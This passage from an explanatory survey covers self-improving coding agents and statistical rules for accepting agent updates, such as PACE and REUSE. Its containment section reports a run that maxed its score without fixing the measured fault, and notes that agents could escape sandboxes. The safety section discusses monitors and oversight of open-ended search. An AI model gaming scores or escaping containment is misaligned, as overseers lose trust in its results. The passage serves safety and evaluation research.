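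Two other systems give agents more to learn from. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), several parents pool their code changes and test results before each one modifies itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task, because it is hard to tell from a single failure which feature of an agent caused it. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents edit the procedure that generates new agents, which DGM does not allow, and extends the method beyond programming.

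By November 2026, DGM was reaching much higher scores with newer models. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* ran it on 60 tasks from the newer SWE-bench Pro benchmark. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DGM raised the score from 60.0% to 86.7%, and HGM raised it to 88.3%. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, which started at 33.3%, DGM reached 50.0% and HGM reached 48.3%. The DeepSeek run of DGM cost about $45 for 810 task attempts. Per attempt, that was roughly a hundredth of the cost of SWE-bench testing in 2025.

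Better models have made more difference than evolution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 64.0% of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks in DGM's simple starting harness, without any search. In 2025, DGM's fully evolved agent solved 50.0% of a 200-task set that includes those 50.

### Containment and human review

Every agent in the 2025 experiments ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that kept it from altering the host computer. Each run had a strict time limit and restricted network access. The archive recorded every change and test result, so the experimenters could trace an agent's ancestry or return to an earlier version. They monitored scores and code changes, found no harmful behaviour, and did not deploy any of the agents in real software development.

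However, the search tested each child and admitted it to the archive automatically, and people reviewed the changes only afterwards. In a side experiment, one run reached the maximum score without fixing the fault the score was supposed to measure. A rule based on the score would have chosen that agent, but the experimenters noticed the problem because they read the code. This shows why someone has to read the code before release.

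Zhang and colleagues also warn that coding benchmarks do not measure safety or robustness, so a long search could amplify unwanted behaviour over generations. The code might eventually become too complicated for people to follow. They suggest that the search could also improve safety if the evaluator measured it, perhaps with a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that can stop the rest.

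### The minimal criterion

To enter DGM's archive, a child agent only has to run and still be able to edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent or any other agent. Researchers in open-ended search call such a requirement a minimal criterion. It is modeled on natural evolution, in which an organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce.

Minimal criterion coevolution evolves mazes together with the programs that try to solve them. A program may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one program solves it. Neither population has a score to maximise, yet both the mazes and the solutions grow more complex over time. DGM also uses a minimal criterion to decide which agents to keep, but it favours high scores when it chooses parents.

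Keeping weak candidates helps when an improvement takes several edits, as it did for the skills that Ma and colleagues evolved. Suppose a redesign needs two edits, each with a one-in-20 chance of appearing in any child, and the first edit lowers the score until the second is in place. A search that keeps only improvements needs both edits to appear in the same child, which has a one-in-400 chance. A search that keeps the half-finished agent needs about 20 children to get the first edit and another 20 from that agent to get the second. A search limited to 80 children therefore has a realistic chance of finding the redesign only if it keeps the half-finished agent.

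Similarly, two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A search that discarded every child worse than its parent would have ended that lineage at iteration 4. The version that always chose the best agent as the parent stopped at 39.7%, perhaps because it could not build on lower-scoring agents, but a single run cannot show that this was the reason.

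A company can set a higher bar for deploying an agent than for keeping it in the archive, because a poor parent wastes only some computation, while a poor release affects users. The search also needs many possible parents, but the company needs to release only one agent. The company can therefore keep 40 agents in the archive, reject all but one for release, and reject that one as well if it fails.

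An agent can serve as a parent in the search if it can still edit code. Before deploying it, a team would also need to check its code for anything unsafe, test for lost abilities, and compare it with the agent it would replace on fresh tasks, using a suitable statistical test (the subject of the next section).

This separation works only if the archive's low bar applies to performance alone. Every candidate, including the weak ones, needs the same containment, because a coding agent executes commands while it is being tested and can do damage if it escapes its sandbox, even if it is never released.

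### The safety debate over open-ended search

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that open-ended systems pose risks of their own. They define these systems by their novelty and learnability. For an engineer who has studied every agent up to generation 10, novelty means that however hard generation 15 is to predict, some later generation will be harder. Learnability means that a colleague who has studied the agents up to generation 15 can predict generation 20 better than that engineer can.

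The later candidates in a search for novelty are hard to assess in advance. An ordinary reinforcement learning system will probably do whatever earns a high reward, but a search for novelty has no such target, so observers have little to guide them. Its designers can influence it only through how they set it up, and they may specify their goals incorrectly.

Alignment, which means making a system's goals match those of the people responsible for it, is harder when an agent rewrites itself. A safety test result applies only to the version tested, and the next version may behave differently. Components that are harmless on their own can also cause harm when combined. Small early differences compound, so rerunning the search may not reproduce a problem that someone wants to investigate.

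DGM fits this description only in part. It has an explicit target, the benchmark score, and Zhang and colleagues leave search without a single fixed objective to future work. Its archive keeps every ancestor of a problematic agent, so the problem is much easier to trace, even if a second run would turn out differently. The point about outdated safety tests applies fully, since each child agent is a new program.

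One reply to the argument is that the search can stay open while people restrict what leaves it. Sheth and colleagues partly support this themselves. They suggest that people could filter the outputs a search builds on, run risky searches in simulations, and set fixed rules that put some regions off limits while the search explores the rest freely. Restricting release interferes even less with the search, because a strange or unsafe candidate can remain in the archive as a parent. Reviewers need to examine only the finished agent proposed for release.

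Learnability also supports this reply. If studying more generations makes later ones easier to predict, reviewers can pause a search, study the generations so far and then let it continue. A search whose outputs remained incomprehensible after study would not count as open-ended under this definition.

But the reply depends on reviewers who can judge what they are given. Sheth and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety. If a search produces strange candidates faster than people can check them, someone has to slow it down, narrow it or accept weaker checks. They propose limiting how complex candidates may become and using layers of oversight, in which a monitor that uses few resources examines everything and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more. People could do the review themselves for a search like DGM, with 80 candidates in two weeks and one eventual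 release, but not for one that produces thousands of releases.

A release restriction also cannot cover a search that runs inside the product. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a user's problem. Its developers would therefore have to limit what any version of it can do.

Sheth and colleagues also consider the objection that too much caution will hold back useful research, especially while these systems are too weak to cause serious harm. That was a reasonable description of DGM in 2025, when its best agent failed half of its tasks. The objection becomes less convincing as the models inside such agents improve, and sandboxing and release reviews require few resources compared with the search.

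### Accepting changes without task scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* takes the idea of a low bar further with ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), a method that never tests candidates on coding tasks during the search. Schmidhuber helped develop it. Like the Gödel machine, ELITE decides on a change by reasoning about the code, but the reasoning comes from a language model and is not a formal proof.

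Each of ten generations begins with one parent. The language model reads the parent's code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements. The agent implements each one separately, producing seven children. The model compares the children's code to find changes that work well together, duplicate each other or conflict. It then selects compatible changes and writes them into a single new agent, again starting from the parent's code.

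Fixed programs check validity at two points. Each of the seven children must contain a change, compile, load its tools and edit only permitted files. The combined agent must also pass short tests of basic operation, such as whether it calls tools in the right order and stops within a set number of steps. It replaces the parent only if it passes.

The researchers compared ELITE with DGM and HGM, running all three with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same starting agent. DGM and HGM used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. None of the methods used the 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified or the 50 from Polyglot. Scores are averages of three runs.

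| Method | Pro (%) | Verified (%) | Polyglot (%) | Task attempts in search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE nearly matched the other methods on tasks that they had used and it had not, and it did better on both of the other benchmarks. None of DGM's large gain on Pro carried over to the other two benchmarks, whereas in 2025 its gain on SWE-bench had carried over to Polyglot. ELITE's time advantage depends partly on settings, since DGM modified one agent at a time while ELITE worked on seven, but avoiding 800 task attempts would save time and money under any settings.

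ELITE's lead on the other benchmarks is less secure than three runs suggest, because all the runs used the same 50 tasks per benchmark, and ten points on Verified is only five tasks. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again scored lower than DGM on Pro (45.6% against 50.0%) and higher on Verified (56.7% against 54.0%) and Polyglot (61.3% against 50.0%), although DGM had only one run with this model. In another single run, a modified ELITE search chose the best of the seven children by testing them on 30 Pro tasks. This raised the Pro score to 91.7% but gave 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot, both lower than standard ELITE. These results suggest that selecting on one benchmark partly fits the agent to that benchmark.

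Much of ELITE's gain may come from repairing an unusually weak starting agent. When the experimenters later tested the first seven children of one run, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on Pro, so almost any sensible edit added at least 16 points. The combined agent scored 81.7%, and later changes added another five points. A more established agent, mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, improved more gradually, from 71.7% to 83.3% over six accepted changes. A model can find a missing error message by reading code, but it may miss a weakness that appears only on difficult tasks.

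The validity checks measure little, but without them the average over the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. In the run the experimenters examined most closely, the check on individual children rejected seven of 48. Six of those were false alarms, and the seventh had edited an off-limits file. The check on combined agents rejected two of seven, for calling tools in the wrong order and for exceeding the limit on calls. This stricter check is probably the one that kept broken agents from becoming parents.

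Passing the checks is no evidence of improvement. Two of the five changes accepted in that run lowered the Pro score, and the search could not detect the drops. A team that stopped the search right after one of those changes would have an agent that had passed every check but was worse than the previous version. ELITE also keeps only one line of descent, so it cannot return to a better ancestor, and its developers suggest adding an archive. ELITE searches without task scores, but anyone who wants to use the result still has to test it against the incumbent first.

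## PACE and the statistics of accepting a change

Testing a new agent against the incumbent requires a rule for what counts as better. Most self-improving systems score both versions on a small development set and keep the new one if its score is higher, a rule often called greedy acceptance. ZayxShawn (2026), an independent researcher, argues that this rule is the weak point of such systems. The paper, released in June 2026, proposes a stricter rule called Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation (PACE). "Anytime-valid" means that the limit on errors holds no matter how often someone checks the result or when they stop.

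### How false acceptances add up

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) gives an example of a mistake made by the greedy rule. A language model proposed telling an agent that writes programs to check its program against the first example in the task before finishing. On 40 validation problems, the new version scored higher on four, lower on two and the same on 34. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the greedy rule accepted the change, but the new version did worse than the old one on separate test problems.

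Four improvements out of six changes is very weak evidence, because a fair coin gives at least four heads in six tosses 34% of the time. One such mistake may not matter much, but a search makes this decision many times. If a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and the two disagree on eight of 40 items, the candidate has a 36% chance of winning more of those eight than it loses. A loop that tested 200 such candidates in independent comparisons would accept about 73 of them.

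Reusing the same items can slow down false acceptances. If the agent's answers never vary, every acceptance raises the score to beat by at least one item, so 40 items allow at most 40 acceptances. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, and note that an incumbent that scored well by luck may also block real improvements. If answers are partly random and the loop reruns both versions each time, the incumbent's lucky score doesn't carry over to the next comparison, and false acceptances can continue indefinitely.

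### Larger sets, stricter tests and fresh data

A larger development set gives better protection against harmful changes. Suppose a candidate is two points worse than the incumbent and the two disagree on a fifth of all items. The candidate will score higher about 32% of the time on 40 items, but only 7% of the time on 1,000. But a candidate that makes no difference will score higher slightly less than half the time on a set of any size, and its chances rise slightly as the set grows because exact ties become rarer.

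Sun, Zeng and colleagues at Purdue University measured this in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026). They had a language model repeatedly change a program that classifies land by its tree cover, with up to eight proposals in each of 200 rounds. Over 30 runs with a development set of 2,000 items, greedy acceptance adopted 75 changes that brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. With 10,000 items it still adopted 71 such changes, but the development set overstated the final gain by an average of 0.15 points instead of 0.43.

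The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false acceptance below 5% over 200 tests, each test must have an error rate of at most 0.025%. A candidate that never loses to the incumbent then needs 12 wins instead of five. Sun and colleagues divided 5% among 1,600 possible comparisons and had no false acceptances. But with 2,000 items, the final program improved by only 2.35 points, compared with 7.04 under greedy acceptance. With 10,000 items it improved by 6.90, so the correction limits improvement mainly when data are scarce.

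ZayxShawn also objects that such corrections require the number of tests in advance. Bonferroni does, but some corrections do not. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) give the *k*th test an error rate of 0.05 / [k(k + 1)], and these rates add up to 0.05 even if the tests never end. The drawback is that the rates shrink quickly, to about 0.00045 by the tenth test.

Using new items for every comparison stops later candidates from fitting the old ones. But it requires a steady supply of labelled examples, which many teams do not have, and the greedy rule is still just as likely to accept a change because of a lucky score. Hu and Tang show that if every proposal is slightly harmful, greedy acceptance makes the agent steadily worse even on fresh items. They tried drawing a new set for every generation in one setting, and the final result was no better, although they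 made only three runs.

### A test that works by betting

PACE compares the candidate and the incumbent on the same items, one at a time. An item is a win if only the candidate gets it right and a loss if only the incumbent does. PACE ignores items that both get right or both get wrong, since they give no information about which is better. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each remaining item has at most a 50% chance of being a win.

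The test then works like a gambler who suspects that a coin favours heads. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and always bets the same fraction, λ, of their current wealth on a win. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. If wins and losses are equally likely, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

½ × (1 + λ) + ½ × (1 − λ) = 1.

The gambler can expect to make money only if the candidate really wins more often than it loses. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false acceptance. If the items run out first, PACE keeps the incumbent.

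ZayxShawn uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, each loss halves it, and the target is 20. Reaching the target takes eight straight wins (1.5⁸ = 25.6), since seven give only 17.1. With one loss, it takes ten wins (28.8), since nine give only 19.2. The program-writing agent's four wins and two losses would have given 1.27, so PACE would have rejected the change that the greedy rule accepted.

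To see why the error limit holds, imagine 1,000 worthless candidates, each with its own gambler who starts with 1. A gambler who reaches 20 stops and keeps the money. Stopping cannot turn a fair game into a profitable one, so on average the gamblers together still hold at most 1,000. So at most 50 of them, or 5%, can be expected to reach 20. This is true for any number of items and no matter when anyone looks at the results, so the experimenter can check after every item. The result is called Ville's inequality, after work that Jean Ville published in 1939, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). It is related to Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as an extension of Markov's to every moment of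 a process at once.

The standard alternative is a fixed-size paired test, often called McNemar's test. It counts wins and losses in the same way, but the experimenter chooses the number of items beforehand and checks the result only at the end. The candidate passes if a fair coin would produce at least as many wins as the candidate got no more than 5% of the time. This 5% limit on false passes no longer holds if the experimenter checks after every item and stops at the first pass. A candidate that is only as good as the current system then has about a 10% chance of passing by the twentieth disagreement, and the chance keeps rising after that.

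The permission to keep checking has a price, which the table shows for α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5.

| Losses so far | Wins needed, fixed-size test | Wins needed, PACE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 12 | 15 |

PACE needs two or three more wins in each case, but it can stop early when a candidate is clearly better, or continue if more items become available. A team with exactly 40 items and no prospect of more benefits only from the early stopping.

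### Small improvements rarely pass

If PACE uses each of 40 items once, a candidate must be at least eight items ahead, or 20% of the set, when it is accepted. It needs a larger lead if it has lost any items. An edit that really improves accuracy by three or four points will almost never be accepted.

Adding items does not always solve this. With λ = 0.5, it takes about 1.7 wins to make up for one loss, so the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. Suppose only the candidate is right on 12.5% of items and only the incumbent is right on 7.5%. The candidate is five points better, a useful gain, but it wins only 62.5% of the disagreements. The wealth will tend to shrink, and PACE may never accept the candidate, however many items are tested. With λ = 0.25, the wealth would tend to grow, but it would typically take about 95 disagreements, or 475 items,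 to reach 20. Wu and colleagues report the same problem in their simulations, where a fixed bet of 0.2 was too large for weak improvements.

One solution is to divide the starting wealth among several gamblers who each bet a different fraction. Their combined bets are still fair, so the error limit holds. Gao et al. and Wu et al. both use fractions of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

Large tests can also take too long. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent, designed at JPMorgan, whose changes to its own harness must pass a test of this kind. Sengupta left the test out of the live coding experiments because it would have taken too long.

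### With and without a real gain to find

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, mostly on school word problems from GSM8K. The weights stayed fixed, and another language model proposed one edit to the prompt each round. The development set had 40 problems, and a separate audit set of 120 measured whether each accepted edit had really helped.

The first experiment had five runs per model. Its starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so there was one large improvement to find among many useless edits. The second had three runs per model and no planted improvement, and the models answered with some randomness. The table compares greedy acceptance with PACE and gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

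| Real gain available? | Model size (billions) | Greedy: acceptances per run | Greedy: false (%) | Greedy: change in accuracy | PACE: acceptances per run | PACE: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.5 | 3.4 | 42 | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| Yes | 3 | 3.0 | 30 | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| No | 0.5 | 20.7 | 82 | −5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No | 1.5 | 15.3 | 72 | −3 | 0.3 | −1 |
| No | 3 | 13.3 | 100 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

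When there was a real gain, PACE accepted it in every run and accepted nothing else. It also evaluated about 18% fewer development problems than the greedy rule, because it could stop early. The 20-point difference in accuracy for the largest model is uncertain, because the greedy results had a standard deviation of 30 points between runs.

The fixed-size paired test did as well as PACE in this experiment, making one correct acceptance per run with the same gains. When there was no improvement to find, it accepted fewer than one edit per run. Most of the improvement over greedy acceptance therefore comes from requiring real evidence, and little from the betting. ZayxShawn argues that PACE is less sensitive than the fixed-size test to the choice of α and the number of items. PACE did find the planted gain at every setting tested, with α from 0.01 to 0.10 and 20 to 80 items, but a gain of 57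 points is easy to detect. In a version with a smaller planted gain of about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them with no false acceptances. The greedy rule captured all 18, but 17% of its acceptances were false.

These results are less precise than the percentages suggest. PACE accepted only ten changes in the first experiment, five per model. All ten acceptances were correct, but that is compatible with a true error share of up to 26%. In the second experiment, the averages of 0.3 mean that PACE accepted one change across three runs for each of the two smaller models, and the reported error rates imply that both acceptances were false.

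The audit also counts an edit as false if accuracy did not change. All of the greedy acceptances for the largest model were false by this definition, yet its accuracy did not fall, so many of those edits probably had no effect. Hu and Tang looked for the damage that ZayxShawn had reported in cases where no real gain is available. In their pre-registered runs on banking queries, greedy loops with 16 items ended only 0.6 points below the starting instruction, with a standard error of 0.7, and four of the eight runs lost no accuracy.

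The PACE experiments used small models from one family, tested only prompt edits, and had at most five runs per setting. ZayxShawn repeated them on another arithmetic benchmark and a set of science questions, with similar results. Gao and colleagues ran a broader test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. The agents could change their reasoning rules, context selection, memory and workflow. Each of 30 rounds tested one candidate on up to 40 items drawn from a pool of 200. The tasks were multi-step questions, reading with arithmetic, and programming, with five runs for each of the six combinations of model and task.

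PACE made no false acceptances in five of the six combinations, and in the sixth they averaged 6.7%. Under greedy acceptance, false acceptances averaged 35 to 65%. But PACE accepted only 4 to 16% of the candidates that were real improvements, while the greedy rule accepted 38 to 60%. Greedy acceptance ended slightly ahead, with an average gain of 23.6 points over the six combinations, compared with 22.4 for PACE.

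A high rate of false acceptances therefore does not necessarily produce a worse final agent. These agents were deliberately given weaknesses at the start, which left room for large gains, and the greedy rule accepted enough real improvements to outweigh its mistakes. However, its largest drop in test score during a run averaged about five points, while PACE's was close to zero. A team that might stop a search at any moment and use the current version has good reason to prefer PACE.

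### One candidate or a whole run

PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance for each candidate separately. If a search tests 200 worthless candidates at α = 0.05, the guarantee allows up to ten false acceptances on average. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false acceptance, at least one would be almost certain.

The real number of false acceptances is often much smaller, because 5% is only an upper limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes a 5% sequential test that falsely accepts 3.2% of the time. With a small development set, the rate can be lower still. If the two versions disagree on eight of 40 items, a worthless candidate must win all eight to be accepted, which happens once in 256 tries. At that rate, 200 worthless candidates would produce fewer than one false acceptance on average.

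A team that wants to limit errors over a whole run has to make each test stricter, as Wu and colleagues do. They calculated how often a betting test with up to 512 comparisons accepts a weak improvement, one that wins 55% of comparisons. It does so 28.7% of the time at α = 0.05, but only 4.6% of the time at the level allotted to the tenth test. In four sets of simulated searches, the stricter rule reduced the share of runs with any false acceptance from 3–4% to 0.2% or less, but it gave worse final results at a higher cost in all four. Nearly all of the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that made no difference, so preventing them brought little benefit.

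ZayxShawn chose the per-candidate limit deliberately. A variant that also controlled errors across rounds missed the planted improvement entirely when α was 0.01. The weaker per-candidate guarantee seems reasonable for choosing the next incumbent inside a search, where a bad choice can still be replaced after later tests. It is harder to defend if every accepted version goes straight to users.

Gao and colleagues propose a compromise called TRUST, which limits the expected share of bad changes among those accepted. After each acceptance, later tests can be more lenient, because one error would then be a smaller share of the total. TRUST had the highest average gain in their study, 24.8 points, and on average 2.8% of its acceptances were false. The formal guarantee is much weaker, because with the settings they used, up to 30% of accepted changes could lower the true score by ten points or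 more.

### Candidates that have learned from the items

The more serious gap in PACE's guarantee comes from reusing the development set. The proof requires that a worthless candidate have at most a 50% chance of winning each disagreement. This holds for a candidate created without any knowledge of the items, but may not hold for one shaped by earlier results on them.

In the extreme case, a proposer sees eight questions that the incumbent got wrong and writes their answers into the prompt. The candidate wins all eight, and if it loses none before then, PACE is certain to accept it, although it may be no better on any other question. This can also happen more gradually, because a proposer that reads failed examples tends to write advice that suits them. Even a proposer that sees only which edits passed will build on those that happened to suit the development set. Some loops also use the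 development set to choose the best of several candidates and then test the winner on the same items. Hu and Tang note that choosing the best candidate this way and reusing items each invalidate PACE's guarantee.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why ordinary corrections don't solve the problem. Correcting for the number of candidates is enough if all of them are fixed before anyone looks at the test data, but not if each candidate depends on earlier results, because the test data have then already influenced the candidates they are used to evaluate. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that when organisers of machine learning competitions re-score the best entries on an unused test set, they frequently find that the entries had overfitted the old one. Population-based training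 faces the same risk because it reuses its validation tasks heavily.

ZayxShawn acknowledges that the proof does not cover this reuse and relies on the experiments instead. Those experiments had a separate audit set, so they show that PACE worked under the reuse that took place, but not how it would perform in a longer search or with a proposer that is better at exploiting what it learns.

Restricting what the search learns is one way to restore a guarantee. Dwork and colleagues show that if all earlier feedback fits into *k* bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, and a test can correct for all of them. Their method Thresholdout uses a related idea. It compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on the test data and, if the two are close, reveals only that.

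Sun and colleagues apply the counting idea to self-improvement in a method called REUSE. The proposer works with separate development data and learns only which candidate, if any, passed on the protected set. A search with eight candidates per round and three earlier acceptances has about 80 million possible histories by round 100. The error budget for each comparison is then about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a candidate would need more than 50 wins without a loss. This is impossible with 40 items but feasible with several thousand.

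In the land-classification experiment, REUSE made no false acceptances in 30 runs with either the 2,000-item or the 10,000-item set. The program improved by 7.02 points with the smaller set and 7.19 with the larger, about the same as under greedy acceptance. REUSE probably did better than Bonferroni on the smaller set because it uses much of its error budget early. Each first-round comparison gets 50 times as much of the budget as under Bonferroni, which helps if the large gains come first.

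A fixed-size paired test at the 5% level, which Sun and colleagues used as a stand-in for PACE, also did well. It made four false acceptances in 30 runs with 2,000 items and three with 10,000, and the gains were 6.45 and 7.23 points respectively. Reusing the items without a formal guarantee did little harm in this case. But candidates could change only a few parts of a standard classification program, so they had less opportunity to fit particular items than a free-form prompt would.

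All of these tests depend on the evaluator that decides which items are wins, so a kernel that passes the evaluator by computing nothing would also pass PACE. They also measure only whether wins outnumber losses by enough, so PACE can accept a candidate that wins 11 items and loses two, even if users depend on those two. A team that must keep such tasks working needs a separate limit on regressions.

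## Agent updates that must improve without breaking old tasks

An acceptance rule can limit regressions by requiring an update to improve on tasks the current agent fails while preserving most of its successes. Cai, Zhang and colleagues worked out what such a rule can guarantee when the harness changes but the language model doesn't, in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (September 2026).

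### Two measurements and a rule

The theory divides user tasks into those the incumbent fails, whose share is Z, and those it already succeeds at, called retained tasks. The rule then measures two quantities.

- L, the improvement, is Z times the candidate's average gain in reward on the failed tasks. If the incumbent fails 30% of tasks and the candidate fixes a fifth of those, L is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.
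- D is the average size of the change in reward on the retained tasks. It stands for possible losses, but it counts changes in both directions, so doing better on a retained task also raises D.

In the worst case, every change on a retained task is a loss, so the candidate's overall gain is at least L − (1 − Z) × D.

The rule accepts a candidate only if the measured L is at least τ, the measured D is at most δ, and the following margin is positive:

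Δ = τ − e_L − (1 − Z + e_Z) × (δ + e_D).

Here Z is the measured failure rate, and e_L, e_Z and e_D are the margins of error for the three measurements. The last condition ensures that the required improvement outweighs the permitted losses even if every measurement is off by its full margin.

Suppose a team tests two candidates against an incumbent that succeeds on 700 of 1,000 tasks, with both τ and δ set to 0.05. Without measurement error, Δ is 0.05 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.015, so any accepted candidate gains at least 1.5 percentage points.

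| Candidate | Failures fixed | Successes broken | L | D | Overall success (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 of 300 | 42 of 700 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 74.8 | Rejected |
| Second | 60 of 300 | 21 of 700 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 73.9 | Accepted |

The first candidate is better overall, and PACE would accept it, but it breaks too many old tasks. The rule gives up 0.9 points of overall success to halve the number of broken tasks. This trade makes sense if users rely on what the agent already does, but not if they mostly bring new problems.

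Because D is an average, limiting it does little to protect small groups of tasks. If 35 of the 700 retained tasks came from one customer and a candidate broke all 35 but no others, D would be 0.05 and the candidate could pass. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter version that limits the average change in every group above a chosen size. Covering groups as small as 5% of the retained tasks can require about 20 times as many test tasks.

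### What the theorems guarantee

Under the theorem on reliable acceptance, the probability that the rule accepts a candidate whose true gain is below Δ is at most β, the combined chance that any of the margins of error fails. This probability applies to all candidates tested, not just the accepted ones. If a rule accepts only 2% of candidates, a β of 5% would allow every acceptance to be a mistake.

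The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the mix of user tasks does not depend on which agent is in use, and that tasks arrive in a stable stream, with tasks far apart in it nearly independent. It also assumes that the team freezes the candidate before testing it, uses test tasks that played no part in creating it, and runs both versions afresh several times on each task with the evaluator's settings fixed. After accepting a candidate, the team has to collect the retained tasks again, because the new agent succeeds on different tasks and the team used the old data in selecting it.

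The evaluator's reward also has to match what users want. If the two can differ by up to ε on any output, the guaranteed gain shrinks by 2ε. In the example, an ε of 0.0075 would reduce the guaranteed gain to zero.

A second theorem gives the chance of finding an acceptable update in a pool of N candidates. A candidate qualifies if its true L and D meet chosen targets. P is the probability that one attempt produces a qualified candidate, and P⁺ is the probability that it produces one that clears both targets by the full width of the confidence intervals. The chance of adopting a qualified candidate then lies between

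(1 − β) × [1 − (1 − P⁺)ᴺ] and 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ.

With P = 10%, P⁺ = 4%, β = 5% and 20 candidates, the chance is between 53% and 88%. The upper limit is below 100% because the pool may not contain a good candidate. Most of the gap between the limits comes from candidates that qualify by too small a margin for the test to confirm.

This theorem assumes that the attempts are independent and start from the same history and context. It also assumes that all the confidence intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − β, and that the team adopts a candidate whenever at least one passes. Adding candidates does not always raise the lower limit, because a larger pool needs wider intervals to keep the same β, and wider intervals lower P⁺.

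### Good candidates turned away

Cai and colleagues illustrated the theory on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini as the fixed model. They used three methods to generate 288 harness changes in pools of four. A change needed an L of at least 0.05 and could lose no more than half of the retained tasks. The acceptance test used 48 tasks. In a separate audit, they then ran both versions three times on each of 56 other tasks.

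| How the changes were produced | Changes | Met the target in the audit | Passed the acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 96 | 37 | 2 |
| Revised after seeing the agent's work | 96 | 25 | 0 |
| Revised after also seeing which tasks passed | 96 | 33 | 0 |

Both accepted changes met the target in the audit, but the test rejected 93 others that also met it. Some of the 93 may have met it by luck, since the audit was noisy too. At least one was a real improvement, succeeding in 89 of 168 fresh runs, compared with 56 of 168 for the incumbent. In the acceptance test, this candidate had fixed seven of the 48 tasks, or 14.6%, but the lower end of the confidence interval was 3.8%, below the required 5%. Under the error limits used, a candidate had to fix nine of the 48 tasks, or 19%, to demonstrate an improvement of 5%.

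Although the test was so hard to pass, passing it did not guarantee an overall gain. In the audit set for the candidate just described, the incumbent had originally failed 39 of the 56 tasks. Losing half of the other 17 would lower the success rate by about 15 points, three times the required improvement. Meeting a stricter target, with an L of at least 0.10 and a loss of at most a quarter, would guarantee a gain on that set. In the audit, 26 changes met this stricter target, but none had passed the acceptance test. The experiment therefore shows how much a cautious rule can reject, but it doesn't test the central guarantee.

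More runs would let the rule accept more good candidates, but the number needed can be very large. In the earlier example, where Δ was 0.015 before allowing for error, the paper's general error formulas would require more than 50,000 runs of each version on every test task, though tighter formulas would reduce this. Using very few runs also inflates D. If both versions solve a task half the time, three runs of each will still show an average change of 0.31.

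A better incumbent is harder to replace. If every task either succeeds or fails and the incumbent's success rate is J, a candidate can gain at most 1 − J, but the rule requires a gain of more than J × δ to cover the permitted losses. With δ = 0.05, no candidate can pass once J reaches 95.2%, even with perfect measurement. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that subtracts the candidate's own measured losses instead of the full allowance, so a harmless improvement can still pass. But the gains to be measured still shrink as the incumbent improves. In the design they prove sufficient, halving the remaining gap to a perfect score requires about 16 times as many runs.

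### Gates in two working systems

Practical systems use simpler checks without formal guarantees. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei in which one agent does the tasks, another evaluates the results, a third proposes changes to the harness and a fourth decides which changes to accept. To diagnose a failure, the system compares the failed attempt with a successful one that the agent produced after being given the answer.

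The gatekeeper first inspects the text of the change. A language model scores from 0 to 1 how far the change copies failed questions and their answers into the harness, and the gatekeeper rejects any change that scores above 0.8. It also rejects any change that adds more than five worked examples to a file, since these can lengthen the prompt without making the agent more capable. Rejected changes go back with a reason, for up to three revisions.

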